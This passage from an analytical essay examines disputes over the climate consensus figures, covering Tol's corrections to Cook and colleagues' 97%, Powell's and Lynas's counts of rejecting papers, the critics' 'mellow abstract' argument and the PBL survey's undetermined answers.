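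share of final ratings that are wrong = (0.33 × 0.185) + 0.006 = 0.067

So 6.7% of the final ratings, or about 800 abstracts, are wrong. To estimate where those abstracts belong, Tol used the changes that raters had made while settling disagreements. He averaged these changes across all seven levels and applied the average to every level, adjusting only for the ends of the scale.

On balance, the raters' changes had moved abstracts towards the rejecting end of the scale, mostly because the raters withdrew endorsements. A move from level 3 to level 4 means they decided that an abstract does not imply an endorsement after all, while a move from level 4 to level 5 means they decided that an abstract they thought took no position implies that humans have little effect on the climate. Tol's method treats these as the same correction because each is one step along the scale.

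It therefore reclassifies 532 of the no-position abstracts, 293 as rejections and 239 as endorsements. After smaller changes elsewhere, endorsements rise from 3,896 to 4,025 and rejections from 78 to 379, which puts the consensus at 91.4% (4,025 of 4,404).

Tol's correction lowers the consensus mainly because so many abstracts state no position. There are 102 of these level 4 abstracts for every one that rejects human-caused warming, so moving just 1% of them to the rejecting side would double the number of rejections. Tol moves 3.7%, which accounts for 293 of his 301 additional rejections. If we apply his correction only to the endorsing and rejecting abstracts, the consensus is 97.8%, compared with 98.0% before any correction.

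In their reply, Cook and colleagues report that when raters changed an abstract from no position to something else, it became a rejection in 1.8% of cases, whereas Tol assumes 55%. Using the observed changes for each category, they calculate a consensus of 97.2%. The disagreement does not depend on how many ratings were wrong. Even if 532 abstracts rated as having no position did belong elsewhere, 1.8% of them would be about 10 rejections, and the consensus would again be 97.8%.

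Cook and colleagues also charge that Tol did not identify any of the roughly 300 extra rejections. This alone would not refute him, because errors can usually be estimated statistically without being identified. But anyone could check his estimate by reading a random sample of 1,000 silent abstracts, which should contain about 37 rejections. Cook and colleagues do not report any in the 1,000 they reread, though they were looking for statements of uncertainty. The ratings and titles were public, and a critic could have read a few hundred of the abstracts in a week or two.

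The reply has a weakness because it relies on the raters to reveal their own errors. They all accepted the consensus, and if they shared a tendency to overlook rejections, they would have agreed with each other and their ratings would not have shown the mistake. Authors' ratings of their own papers do not have this problem. Authors found a rejection somewhere in the full text of 1.5% of the papers whose abstracts the raters had put at level 4. Tol's correction would require 3.7% of such papers to have one in the abstract. His 91% therefore fails this test too, and it gives no reason to revise the 97%.

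### Removing papers about other subjects

Tol's other correction would increase the number of papers counted as taking no position. Most of the abstracts concern the effects of climate change or policies to limit it. He argues that someone who studies carbon taxes is an expert on taxes, and that their acceptance of human-caused warming is not evidence for it. He would therefore classify every paper on impacts or mitigation as neutral, or leave it out.

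That leaves 749 endorsements and 58 rejections in papers on methods and past climates, a consensus of 92.8%. Tol then assumes that the raters read too many endorsements into these papers too, in the same proportions as for impacts and mitigation. Removing about 233 of the 749 endorsements and almost none of the rejections reproduces his published result of 89.9%. He concludes that up to 10% of papers "explicitly disagree", but 45 of the 58 rejections are implicit, and the 10% is a share of papers with a position, not of all papers. With explicit statements only, his own figure for disagreement is 6.2%.

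By his count, 95% of the abstracts state no position. If he thought they belonged in the denominator, he would have to report a consensus of about 4%. He reports 89.9% because he also sets them aside.

Cook and colleagues reply that people who study the impacts of warming, or ways to limit it, generally accept that humans cause it, so any blanket assumption should be that they endorse the consensus. They add that reading each abstract is more precise than any such assumption. This is a good defence of the ratings, because an abstract that says emissions warm the planet endorses the claim, whoever wrote it. It is a weaker defence of the 97% as a measure of what specialists have concluded from evidence. Tol calls the 97% a vote of confidence by the broader climate literature in the much smaller literature on causes, which seems a fair description of what the study measured. He also suggests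 that researchers who accept human-caused warming are more likely to choose to study impacts or policy. If so, the consensus would be higher across all subjects than among people who study causes.

The 92.8% doesn't measure those people's views either. The methods category also includes papers on measurement and modelling techniques, so one would need to pick out the papers that test what caused the warming. In an online comment that Cook and colleagues quote, Tol himself said that such papers almost unanimously find that humans played a dominant role.

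The search can also exclude papers before anyone rates them. When Tol repeated the search in 2013, he found 13,458 papers, and when he removed the word "global" from "global climate change", he found 53,359. He argues that specialist authors often use narrower terms, so the search misses many of their papers. Cook and colleagues answer that much of the additional literature concerns regional climate. Tol concedes that he doesn't know which way any bias would run, so this objection limits how far the 97% can be generalised but doesn't support a different number.

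His evidence on the raters' consistency bears more directly on the abstracts that state no position. He averaged the ratings in successive groups of 500, in the order the raters made them. About 24% of these averages fell outside the range that should contain 95% of them. Cook and colleagues traced nearly all the variation to changes in how often raters chose "no position". When they repeated the test using the consensus percentage, only 1.7% of the groups fell outside the range. Raters do seem to have shifted the line they drew between implied endorsement and no position. That makes the 32.6% less reliable but has little effect on the 97%, which weakens the argument for preferring the lower figure because it seems to require less judgement.

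Tol never disputed the conclusion. In the 2014 article, he says he has no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming. In his 2016 *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, he asked Cook and colleagues to clarify their procedures and wrote that doing so would establish the study as "our best estimate of the consensus".

### A share of papers and a share of scientists

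The objections have more force against the phrase "97% of scientists", because a share of papers gives more weight to people who publish more and to people whose papers happen to match the search. Hobbs illustrates this with two well-known climate scientists, James Hansen, who has long warned about global warming, and Richard Lindzen, who is sceptical of the danger. Of their abstracts that took a position, 19 supported the consensus and 3 opposed it. That is 86% support, even though one of the two scientists is a prominent critic.

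Counting authors instead of abstracts removes the extra weight of prolific writers but introduces a different distortion, because papers with more authors count for more. Endorsing abstracts had 3.4 authors on average and rejecting ones had 2.0, which helps explain why the consensus is slightly higher by author, at 98.4%. The count includes every co-author, whether or not they had anything to do with the sentence that expressed the position.

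An author's papers may also be a poor guide to their opinion. The search found five papers by Roy Spencer, a prominent sceptic. According to Skeptical Science, the raters classified four as taking no position and one as implicit rejection. Those ratings may be accurate, but the four papers with no stated position don't reveal Spencer's views, and counting them as agreement would misrepresent him. The astrophysicist Nir Shaviv complained that the study had wrongly counted him as part of the 97%, but accepted that the raters had classified his abstracts correctly from the text. He said he had worded his doubts cautiously to get them past referees. Skeptical Science responds that he could have rated his own papers in the survey.

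Two cases cannot show how common such mismatches are, and most authors' papers may well match their opinions. Even so, some of the study's defenders treat a result about papers as a result about scientists without comment. In their reply to Tol, Cook and colleagues call their result "~97% expert agreement", and Skeptical Science calls it a consensus of climate science experts. Econlib objected to a stronger version, that 97% of climate scientists who stated a position believe humans are the main cause. The 97.1% figure supports neither the change from papers to scientists nor the change from "a cause" to "the main cause".

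## Powell and Lynas: papers with no position counted as agreement

Tol and Legates both argued for a figure below 97%. James Lawrence Powell, a geologist and writer who accepts that people are warming the planet, thinks the true figure is higher. He argues that Cook and colleagues set aside thousands of papers whose authors agreed but saw no need to say so. In *Climate Scientists Virtually Unanimous* (2015), he reports that 4 of the 69,406 people who wrote peer-reviewed articles on global warming in 2013 and 2014 rejected human-caused warming. He counts all the others as accepting it, which puts the consensus above 99.99%.

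### Why Powell counts only rejections

Powell argues in *Consensus Methodology*, a page on his website, that scientists rarely endorse the leading theory of their field in print because they take it as given. But he says a scientist with solid evidence against the theory will be sure to publish it, so the way to measure agreement is to look for papers that reject the theory. If there are none, Powell concludes that scientists are unanimous as far as we can tell, and that no peer-reviewed evidence shows the theory to be false. In the formula for total agreement, this amounts to setting *q*, the share of those with no stated position who agree, at 1.

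Andy Skuce, one of Cook's co-authors, describes the count in Skeptical Science's *James Powell is wrong about the 99.99% AGW consensus* (AGW means anthropogenic, or human-caused, global warming). Powell added "climate change" to the two search phrases that Cook and colleagues had used and found 24,210 papers from the two years. Five of them, by four authors, explicitly rejected human-caused warming. That makes the consensus 99.98% by paper and 99.99% by author.

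Powell's counts for other years gave similar results. Powell (2012) covered nearly 21 years and found 24 rejecting articles in a literature with 33,690 authors. Other researchers had cited those 24 articles 113 times in total. For 2019, he found 21,813 articles and no rejections, a consensus of 100%.

There is good evidence that scientists who state no position in an abstract often accept human-caused warming. Cook and colleagues' raters put six articles by James Hansen in the no-position group, although he had been warning about global warming for decades. Powell lists 14 other prominent climate scientists, including Michael Mann and Kevin Trenberth, who had 48 such articles between them. But Powell chose people whose views he already knew, and the raters also put most of the sceptic Roy Spencer's papers in the no-position group. These cases show that scientists with either view write abstracts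 that state no position, but not what share of those abstracts comes from each side.

Powell also claims that people with contrary evidence will publish it, but this is about evidence more than opinion. A fisheries biologist who privately doubts that humans are causing global warming may have no evidence either way, and Powell would count all of that biologist's papers as agreement. The lack of papers rejecting human-caused warming therefore supports his conclusion about published evidence better than his conclusion about what scientists believe.

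Powell also makes it hard for a paper to count as a rejection. In the 2019 count, he read an abstract only if the title suggested doubt. A paper then counted as a rejection only if it clearly stated that the theory was false or that something else better explained the warming. Powell gives the example of a paper that compared satellite temperatures with the theory's predictions and concluded that it could not reliably support the view that human activities are warming the planet by strengthening the greenhouse effect. Powell considers this a discrepancy of the kind every theory has, so the paper is part of his 100%. He may be right that it falls short of a rejection, but it is hard to see how it could count as agreement. Unlike Cook and colleagues, Powell has no category for uncertain papers.

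### Rejections that are only implied

Skuce mainly objects that Powell overlooks papers that reject human-caused warming by implication, for example by proposing that a natural process explains most of the warming. Of the 78 abstracts in the 2013 study that rejected human-caused warming, 54 did so implicitly, so counting only explicit rejections would have missed more than two thirds of them.

The effect on the percentage is small, however. Skeptical Science calculates that if only the nine abstracts at level 7 count as rejections and everything else as agreement, the consensus in Cook and colleagues' data is 99.92%. Including all 24 explicit rejections lowers it to 99.80%, adding the 54 implicit ones lowers it to 99.35%, and counting the 40 uncertain abstracts against the consensus as well lowers it to 99.0%. The difference of about two points between 99.0% and 97.1% comes entirely from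 counting the 7,930 abstracts with no stated position as agreement instead of excluding them.

The authors' ratings of their own papers are a better test of Powell's figure because they cover the full text. Nine of the 2,142 self-rated papers were at level 7, the level closest to Powell's definition of a rejection. That is 0.42%, about 20 times the rate he found. The authors rated 39 papers, or 1.8%, as explicitly or implicitly rejecting human-caused warming. The comparison is rough, since those papers are older than the ones Powell counted and only 14% of the authors replied. But it suggests that Powell's search missed many rejections, and that 99.99% is too precise a figure for a method with such a strict definition of rejection.

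Skeptical Science also concedes to Powell that setting aside abstracts that state no position may overstate the share of rejections. A result that contradicts the consensus is novel, so its author is more likely to report it in the abstract than an author who agrees is to restate the accepted view. Nir Shaviv's abstract was an exception, and Skuce admits that the raters misread it as an explicit endorsement.

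### The test on plate tectonics

Powell argued that the method of the 2013 study would fail for any theory that scientists have fully accepted. He looked at 500 recent articles on plate tectonics and found no explicit endorsements and no rejections. The 2013 method divides endorsements by endorsements plus rejections, which in this case would be zero divided by zero.

Skuce, Cook and colleagues (2016) replied to Powell in *Does It Matter if the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming Is 97%* by rating abstracts for their position on plate tectonics. The abstracts were published in 2015 in two journals that cover all of solid-Earth science. Skuce (2017) explains in *New publication* that an abstract counted as an implicit endorsement if it uncritically mentioned a key element of the theory, such as continental drift or subduction (one plate sinking beneath another), or if it referred to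 a vanished continent or ocean, such as Pangaea.

| Journal | Abstracts | Implicit endorsement | No position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Geology* | 265 | 65 (25%) | 200 (75%) |
| *Journal of the Geological Society* | 66 | 30 (45%) | 36 (55%) |
| Both | 331 | 95 (29%) | 236 (71%) |

Of the 331 abstracts, 95 endorsed the theory implicitly, none endorsed it explicitly, and none rejected it. Skuce and colleagues count only endorsements and rejections, so they calculate a consensus of 100%.

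This refutes Powell's claim that the method gives no answer for a settled theory. He found nothing to count because he looked only for explicit statements, and the two sides' results agree on those. When implicit endorsements are also counted, the method can produce a percentage.

But the test also supports much of what Powell says about papers that state no position. Hardly any geologist doubts plate tectonics, yet 71% of the abstracts take no position on it, slightly more than the 66% in the climate study. Skuce explains that many of the papers covered subjects, such as glaciers or minerals, that did not require the theory. He also accepts that the great majority of scientists who wrote climate abstracts with no position, though not all, most likely accept human-caused warming. His dispute with Powell is therefore about whether *q* is exactly 1 or slightly below it.

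Keeping silent papers in the denominator without counting them as agreement works badly for plate tectonics, where it would put acceptance at 29%. If only explicit endorsements counted, as Legates and colleagues wanted for climate, acceptance would be zero. Skeptical Science's *Is the climate consensus 97%, 99.9%, or is plate tectonics a hoax?* makes that comparison to ridicule their method, and the ridicule seems deserved.

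The test cannot show whether Cook's treatment or Powell's is better, because both give 100% agreement when nobody rejects the theory. It is also too small to distinguish 97% from 100%. When something never happens in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the 95 abstracts that take a position, this upper limit is about 3%, which is the share of dissent in dispute.

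Counting 236 geology abstracts with no stated position as agreement requires outside knowledge, as it does with geographers and the round Earth. To test whether the lack of a stated position is itself a sign of agreement, we would also need to count abstracts on a theory that geologists still dispute. If two thirds of those also stated no position, a high share of such abstracts would not be evidence for or against acceptance.

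The criterion for implicit endorsement was also more generous than the one for climate abstracts. In an earlier trial, Skuce used a criterion he calls generous, yet only 5 of 65 articles met it, compared with 95 of 331 in the published test. The size of the no-position group evidently depends a good deal on which papers one reads. Silence about the cause of warming is also harder to interpret than silence about plate tectonics, because subduction makes no sense without moving plates, whereas a warmer sea affects a fishery in the same way whatever warmed it.

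Powell thinks the last three percentage points matter because the public might take a 3% minority for the beginning of a scientific revolution. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues nearly the opposite, that some dissent can make a consensus stronger evidence for a theory. If virtually every expert agrees, rather than all but a few, a layperson has more reason to suspect that most of them adopted the majority opinion without weighing the evidence. He limits the argument to theories about which experts could plausibly be wrong, so it would not apply to the shape of the Earth.

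His argument makes it more important to know whether the authors who stated no position had examined the evidence themselves. Many of the scientists counted in Powell's 99.99% work on fisheries, crops or diseases, and have probably relied on others' conclusions about the cause of warming. This is reasonable, but agreement among 60,000 such scientists does not amount to 60,000 independent judgements.

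### Lynas and colleagues' count

In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) updated the 2013 study and used Powell's definition of consensus for their main result. They searched for English-language articles from 2012 to November 2020 and, like Powell, included the phrase "climate change" without "global" in front of it. The search returned 88,125 papers, and they drew 3,000 at random. Lynas then rated the titles and abstracts on the scale Cook and colleagues had used.

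He classed 282 of the 3,000 as unrelated to climate, mostly because they were about education or public opinion, which left 2,718. Four of these rejected human-caused warming, two implicitly and two explicitly. The main result counts everything else as agreement:

1 − (4 / 2,718) = 99.85%

Since four is a small number, chance could have moved this figure somewhat, and Lynas and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 99.62% to 99.96%. When they exclude abstracts with no stated position, the figure is 99.53%.

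Lynas rated 892 of the 3,000 abstracts as endorsing human-caused warming, but 47 of those were among the 282 he removed. That leaves 845 endorsements in the 2,718, or 31%. The critics' figure of 32% is slightly too high because it divides all 892 by 2,718, which counts the 47 removed papers in the numerator but not the denominator. The totals below are added up from the published ratings and omit four opinion pieces.

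| Subject | Endorse | No position | Reject | No position, share of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts | 306 | 915 | 0 | 75% |
| Methods | 206 | 790 | 3 | 79% |
| Mitigation | 326 | 60 | 0 | 16% |
| Past climates | 6 | 101 | 1 | 94% |

Lynas and colleagues defend the broader definition mainly with the papers on impacts. They think it highly unlikely that researchers who doubted human-caused warming would publish numerous studies of its effects without ever raising the question of its cause. Oreskes made the same assumption in 2004, and it is reasonable. But only 915 of the 1,869 silent papers are about impacts. Nearly all the others concern methods or past climates, where the argument doesn't apply, and all four rejections are in papers on those two subjects. If we count the silent papers on impacts as agreement and leave the rest undecided, 65% of the 2,718 papers agree, compared with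 31% if we count none of the silent papers as agreement and 99.85% if we count them all.

Lynas and colleagues also argue that counting only stated disagreement is clearer and more objective than counting endorsements. They rated every abstract that mentioned future emissions scenarios as an explicit endorsement, because such scenarios imply that human emissions affect the climate. Two studies of the same impact can therefore be classified differently because only one abstract mentions a scenario. Deciding whether an abstract implies an endorsement also takes judgement. Counting disagreement probably is clearer and more objective, since there are only a handful of rejections to argue about, but that doesn't mean it measures what one wants to know.

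### The search for sceptical papers

A random sample of 3,000 will contain few sceptical papers if they are rare, so Lynas and colleagues also searched for them. They took the papers that Cook and colleagues had rated as rejecting the consensus and used a program to find the words that appeared more often in those than in papers supporting it. From the 150 most predictive words, they removed those that seemed to be there by chance, such as "walk" and "nearest", and kept others such as "cosmic" and "rays". A second program scored all 88,125 papers by these words, and Lynas rated the 1,000 with the highest scores.

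He found 28 sceptical papers, including the first on the list and 12 of the first 50. Of the 28, 18 (64%) were implicit rejections, close to the 69% in the 2013 data. This supports Skuce's point that counting only explicit rejections misses most rejections. A search for Cook's two phrases would have missed most of the 28 papers, so the 2013 study may have missed some sceptical papers too.

Only one of the 28 was also in the random sample, so the two searches together found 31 sceptical papers. The share of papers that don't reject human-caused warming is therefore at most about 99.97%.

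The overlap between the random sample and the keyword search also gives a rough idea of how many sceptical papers the keywords missed. Four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000 would mean nearly 120 in the full 88,125, and the keyword search found 28, about a quarter of that number. It also found one of the four in the sample, again a quarter. With so few papers, the total could be anywhere from about 30 to 300, or at most about a third of 1% of the literature.

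Public accounts of the study made its finding sound stronger. Ramanujan (2021), in *More than 99.9% of studies agree*, an article for Cornell University's news service, reports that a survey of 88,125 studies found more than 99.9% agreed that climate change is mainly caused by humans. Lynas and colleagues read 3,000 of those studies chosen at random and 1,000 selected by keyword. Only 19 of the random 3,000 stated that humans are the main cause. The paper's own wording makes the mistake easy to make. Its results section refers to papers that "do not dispute" the consensus, but its discussion begins by claiming over 99% agreement on the "principal role" of human emissions.

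Skeptical Science's article on plate tectonics words this better, saying that 97% of relevant studies agree with the theory of human-caused warming and 99.9% of climate papers don't reject it. The 99.9% still depends on counting explicit rejections. In Cook and colleagues' data, 99.3% of abstracts don't reject the theory.

### The charge of circularity

In their 2023 critique, *Ninety-Nine Percent?*, Dentelski and colleagues accuse Lynas and colleagues of assuming the consensus they set out to measure. The critics argue that we can count papers with no stated position as agreement only if we already know that nearly everyone agrees. Skuce had made the same complaint about Powell.

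The charge of circularity is fair against the claim that 99.85% of papers agree, but not against the claim that 99.85% don't object, which requires no assumption about papers that state no position. Lynas and colleagues explicitly define consensus as the absence of objection, and their result would not be circular if they had kept to that wording throughout.

Independent evidence about the papers with no stated position would also avoid the circular reasoning. The 2013 study collected such evidence by asking authors to rate their own papers. Among papers whose abstracts stated no position, authors rated 54% as endorsing the consensus and 1.5% as rejecting it. Lynas and colleagues did not ask authors for ratings, so their data contain nothing comparable.

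The critics say that the study supports only a range, from 32% to 99.8%. Those bounds are correct, apart from a small error in the 32%. But the critics also treat the two ends as equally unlikely, and the older self-ratings are strong evidence against that. If those self-rated papers are at all typical, the lower end is impossible, because more than half of the papers with no position in the abstract contain an endorsement later in the text. No similar evidence rules out a figure close to the upper end for what the authors believe.

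### Sceptical papers with neutral abstracts

The critics' more original argument is that authors may hide their scepticism. An author whose results contradict the prevailing view has a reason to keep the abstract bland, since a referee may form a bad impression before reaching the evidence. The critics call this the "mellow abstract bias". At least for abstracts, this argument contradicts Powell's claim that people with contrary evidence will be sure to say so.

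To test it, they drew 50 papers at random from lists on two websites that collect papers sceptical of human-caused warming. They read each paper in full to confirm that its conclusions rejected the claim that humans caused most of the recent warming. Two raters then independently scored the papers using Lynas's method. Averaged across the two raters, 54% of the papers were rated as neutral or as endorsing human-caused warming, so Lynas and colleagues would have counted them as part of the consensus.

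The 54% depends heavily on how one combines the two raters' scores. Both raters gave a neutral or endorsing score to 50% of the papers, and at least one did so for 88%, so they agreed on a rejection for only 12%, or six of the 50 papers. They gave the same score on the seven-level scale to 42% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.19. When the critics reduced the scale to two categories, sceptical and everything else, kappa fell to 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

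These results are a reason for caution about any count in which one person rates the abstracts, as Lynas did. They don't measure how reliable he was on ordinary papers, because the critics tested only the hardest cases. It is easy to see, for example, that an abstract on storing carbon in soil isn't a rejection. The low kappa also weakens the critics' own figure of 54%, because it is an average of two sets of scores that hardly agree.

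The 50 papers were drawn at random from lists of sceptical papers, but the lists themselves were not random samples of such papers. People who compile these lists want as many entries as possible, so they may include papers that are only faintly sceptical, which would make the 54% figure too high. They may also miss papers whose scepticism is hard to detect, which would make it too low.

Suppose that 54% is right all the same. The critics warn that it doesn't mean 54% of the neutral papers are sceptical, but they do say that a substantial portion of them might be. A short calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows why this is unlikely. If 54% of sceptical papers have abstracts that hide the fact, then 46% are visible. Lynas found four visible ones, so

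all sceptical papers = 4 / 0.46 ≈ 9

About five of the other 2,714 papers would then be sceptical, which would lower the share of non-sceptical papers from 99.85% to 99.68%.

The critics measured the share of sceptical papers that look neutral. The consensus estimate depends on the share of neutral-looking papers that are sceptical, which also depends on how many sceptical papers there are. If there are few, only a few can be missed, even if a large share of them look neutral.

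Cook and colleagues' data suggest that abstracts may fail to show a paper's rejection of human-caused warming more often than the critics found. Authors rated 39 of their own papers as rejecting it, but the raters had recognized a rejection in only seven of the abstracts. They had classified the other 32, or 82%, as neutral or endorsing. The table applies several rates of hidden rejection to the four papers whose rejection was visible.

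| Share of sceptical papers hidden | Where the share comes from | Sceptical papers in the 2,718 | Not sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Lynas and colleagues' assumption | 4 | 99.85% |
| 54% | Critics' raters, averaged | 9 | 99.7% |
| 82% | Authors' ratings in the 2013 study | 22 | 99.2% |
| 88% | Critics' raters, lower score of the two | 33 | 98.8% |

The authors' ratings also allow a direct check. Among the papers they rated whose abstracts took no position, 1.5% were rejections. At that rate, Lynas and colleagues' 1,869 papers with no stated position would include about 28 rejections, close to the 29 implied by the last row of the table.

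The share of sceptical papers could be somewhat higher because of sampling error. The confidence interval that Lynas and colleagues give implies that another sample of 2,718 papers might have contained about ten visible rejections instead of four. If 88% of sceptical papers cannot be identified from their abstracts, ten visible ones would mean more than 80 in all, and about 97% of the sample would not be sceptical. With the four rejections that Lynas found, that share would fall to 90% only if more than 98% of sceptical papers were hidden in this way. Neither the critics' test nor the authors' ratings suggest a rate that high.

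The critics also give an example of openly stated uncertainty being counted as agreement. In a paper on how urban heat distorts temperature records, Soon and colleagues write in the abstract that scientists cannot yet say with confidence whether the warming since 1850 is mostly human-caused, mostly natural or a combination. The critics correctly point out that Lynas and colleagues would have counted this paper as supporting the consensus. Soon and colleagues stated their uncertainty plainly, but a method that sorts papers only into rejection and agreement groups them with people they disagree with. This happened not to affect the 99.85% figure, because none of the 3,000 abstracts in the random sample was rated "uncertain".

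*Ninety-Nine Percent?* has attracted little attention from other researchers, and a university's record of the paper lists one citation. Lynas and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

Hidden scepticism therefore does little to weaken the finding that very few climate papers reject human-caused warming. But a paper that isn't sceptical may still take no position on the cause. If 54% of the papers with no position in the abstract endorse human-caused warming somewhere in the full text, as authors reported for the earlier literature, then about 68% of Lynas and colleagues' 2,718 papers endorse it and roughly 30% take no position anywhere in the text.

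## Surveys of climate scientists: "don't know" and other undetermined answers

Researchers who survey scientists can ask them directly whether people are warming the planet, so they don't have to guess the views of, say, a fisheries biologist whose papers never mention the cause of warming. But many scientists never return the questionnaire, and some of those who return it answer "I don't know", so the researchers still have to decide whom to count in the denominator.

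The main dispute over undetermined answers concerns a survey that PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, ran with other researchers in March and April 2012. *Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues, 2014) reported that 90% of respondents with more than ten climate papers agreed that greenhouse gases were the dominant cause of recent warming. Critics used the same survey to argue for lower figures of 66%, 47% and 43%.

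### The PBL survey and its main question

Strengers, Verheggen and Vringer (2015) took about 6,000 of the names for *Climate Science Survey* from the search that Cook and colleagues used for their 2013 study, another 2,000 from a database of climate scientists compiled by Jim Prall, and 500 from recent papers. The lists overlapped and some people had no valid address, so the team contacted about 6,550 people. Of these, 1,868 (29%) answered the first question, which asked what fraction of global warming since the mid-20th century was due to human-induced increases in greenhouse gases.

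| Group | Options offered | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | More than 100%; 76–100%; 51–76% | 1,222 | 65% |
| Half or less | 26–50%; 0–25%; less than 0%; there has been no warming | about 235 | 13% |
| Undetermined | "Unknown due to lack of knowledge"; "I do not know"; "Other" | about 410 | 22% |

The option above 100% exists because greenhouse gases may have caused more warming than thermometers recorded. People also emit aerosols, airborne particles that cool the planet, and these would have cancelled the excess.

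When undetermined answers are included in the total, 65% of respondents (66% according to Verheggen) said that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming. Without those answers, the share is 84% (1,222 of about 1,457). Verheggen and colleagues report 90% in their abstract. That figure also excludes undetermined answers, but it averages the answers to two questions and covers only the half of respondents who reported more than ten papers. The average for all respondents is about 85%, according to Verheggen (2014), *FAQ for the article “Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming”*.

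Even the 84% may be slightly low. Prall's database included about 200 people who had signed public statements against mainstream climate science, and the team invited them so that the survey would cover the main criticisms. Verheggen estimates that sceptics who were not scientists made up about 3% of the respondents, or 56 people. If all of them chose an answer of half or less, removing them would raise the 84% to 87%.

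The argument over the 22% has also drawn attention away from a larger group, the 71% of invited people who did not answer. If we assume nothing about them or about the undetermined answers, the bounds for everyone invited are 19% and 96%. The team compared respondents with the full list of invited people on characteristics such as field of expertise and found them representative. This comparison is reassuring, but it can't show whether people in the same field with different views were equally likely to reply.

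### Why people gave undetermined answers

Verheggen (2015), in *PBL survey shows strong scientific consensus that global warming is largely driven by greenhouse gases*, argues that people gave undetermined answers because the question was difficult, not because they disagreed. A respondent might be sure that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming without knowing whether their share was 60% or 110%. The questionnaire had no option for this view, so such a respondent had to guess a range or choose an undetermined answer.

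Of 129 comments from people with undetermined answers, 100 mentioned that the question was difficult. This supports Verheggen's explanation, but the comments came from fewer than a third of the people who gave undetermined answers. A scientist who doubts that greenhouse gases are the main cause of warming could also find it difficult to put a number on their share.

Another question in the same survey gives better evidence. The questionnaire, PBL's *Climate Science Survey* (2012), asked respondents how much greenhouse gases, the sun and four other factors had contributed to warming since pre-industrial times. They could choose from a scale from "strong cooling" to "strong warming", or say that the contribution was unknown or that they did not know. Verheggen and colleagues counted respondents as agreeing if they chose strong warming for greenhouse gases, or chose moderate warming and rated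 no other factor as strong.

| | Greenhouse gases caused more than half | Greenhouse gases were the strongest cause, or tied for strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 65% | 83% |
| Undetermined | 22% | 4% |
| Disagree | 13% | 13% |
| Agree, without undetermined answers | 84% | 86% |

When respondents no longer had to give a number, undetermined answers fell by 18 percentage points and agreement rose by about the same amount, while disagreement hardly changed. If the people with undetermined answers had mostly been doubters, many of them should have disagreed once the question became easier. The simplest reading is that about 80% of the people with undetermined answers thought greenhouse gases were the largest cause and nearly all the others remained undecided.

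The totals alone can't prove this, because the second claim is weaker. Someone who attributes 40% of the warming to greenhouse gases, and less to any other cause, disagrees with the first claim and agrees with the second. If many respondents did that, an equal number with undetermined answers could have switched to disagreeing without changing the totals. About 120 people also dropped out between the two questions. A table showing how each person answered both questions would settle this.

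Verheggen also points out that excluding undetermined answers gives nearly the same figure for both questions, 84% and 86%, while including them gives figures 18 points apart. He illustrates the problem with an imaginary survey that asks for the greenhouse gas share to the nearest percentage point, from −200% to 200%. Almost everyone would answer "I don't know", and keeping those answers in the denominator would give a consensus of a few percent.

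His example is a good argument against treating undetermined answers as disagreement, but it doesn't show that the people who gave them would split the same way as those who gave definite answers. The comparison between the two questions supports that assumption fairly well for the claim that greenhouse gases are the main cause. 65% is still an accurate figure for the share of respondents who were willing to say that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming.

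### "Unknown" and "I do not know"

Verheggen and colleagues combined three kinds of answer that can mean different things. Someone who chooses "I do not know" may work on crops or flood defences rather than the causes of warming. Someone who chooses "Unknown due to lack of knowledge" is making a judgement about the science. If they think the share of warming due to greenhouse gases is unknown, they may well dispute the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report, which attributed most of the recent warming to those gases.

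Of the roughly 410 people with undetermined answers, 164 chose "I do not know". The other 250 or so chose "unknown" or "other". In 2013, Cook and colleagues removed only abstracts that took no position and kept in the denominator those that called the cause uncertain. A similar rule here would remove the 164 and keep the rest, which gives 1,222 of 1,704, or 72%. Cook was also a co-author of the PBL study, which removed all three kinds of answer. The rule that gives 72% is probably too strict, since "other" includes people who wrote that the options were too precise.

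The two answers do seem to come from different people. PBL's *Climate Science Survey. Questions and Responses* compares how several groups answered a later question about how much of recent warming the sun had caused. "I do not know" was least common among respondents who had helped write the 2007 report and those who had signed statements against mainstream climate science. The signatories were also the most likely to say that the sun's share was unknown or more than half. For at least some respondents, then, "unknown" expressed doubt about the mainstream view, so a survey should report it separately from "I do not know".

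Undetermined answers were also common among people who clearly knew the subject. A reader commenting on Verheggen (2014), *Survey confirms scientific consensus on human-caused global warming*, noted that fewer than 80% of the 2007 report's authors had said that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming. The reader took this to mean that almost 20% were unsure about the report's conclusion. Verheggen replied that many could accept a dominant role for greenhouse gases without feeling able to choose between 51–76%, 76–100% and more than 100%. His reply is plausible, particularly because the report covered all of physical climate science, and some of its co-authors would not have worked on the causes of warming.

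The question asked only about greenhouse gases, but Strengers and colleagues believe that many respondents answered for the net effect of all human activity, including the cooling from aerosols. Respondents who knew more about that cooling tended to attribute a larger share of the warming to greenhouse gases. Someone certain that people had caused all the warming could therefore still hesitate over this question.

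### How critics reached 43%

The survey also asked the 1,222 respondents who gave a share above half how confident they were that it was above half, and 797 said at least 95%. Fabius Maximus' *The 97% consensus of climate scientists is only 47%* (2015), a blog post, counts only these 797 as agreeing with the Intergovernmental Panel. They are 43% of all respondents, or 47% if the 164 who chose "I do not know" are excluded.

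This calculation requires more certainty than the statement it is meant to test. The panel's 2007 report called its conclusion "very likely", which means a probability above 90%. A respondent who chose "very likely" in the survey agreed with the panel exactly, but Fabius Maximus counts that person as not agreeing. The panel used the 95% level in 2013, a year after the PBL survey, but for the effect of all human activity. Fabius Maximus later added a note acknowledging the difference between the two reports but kept the 43% figure.

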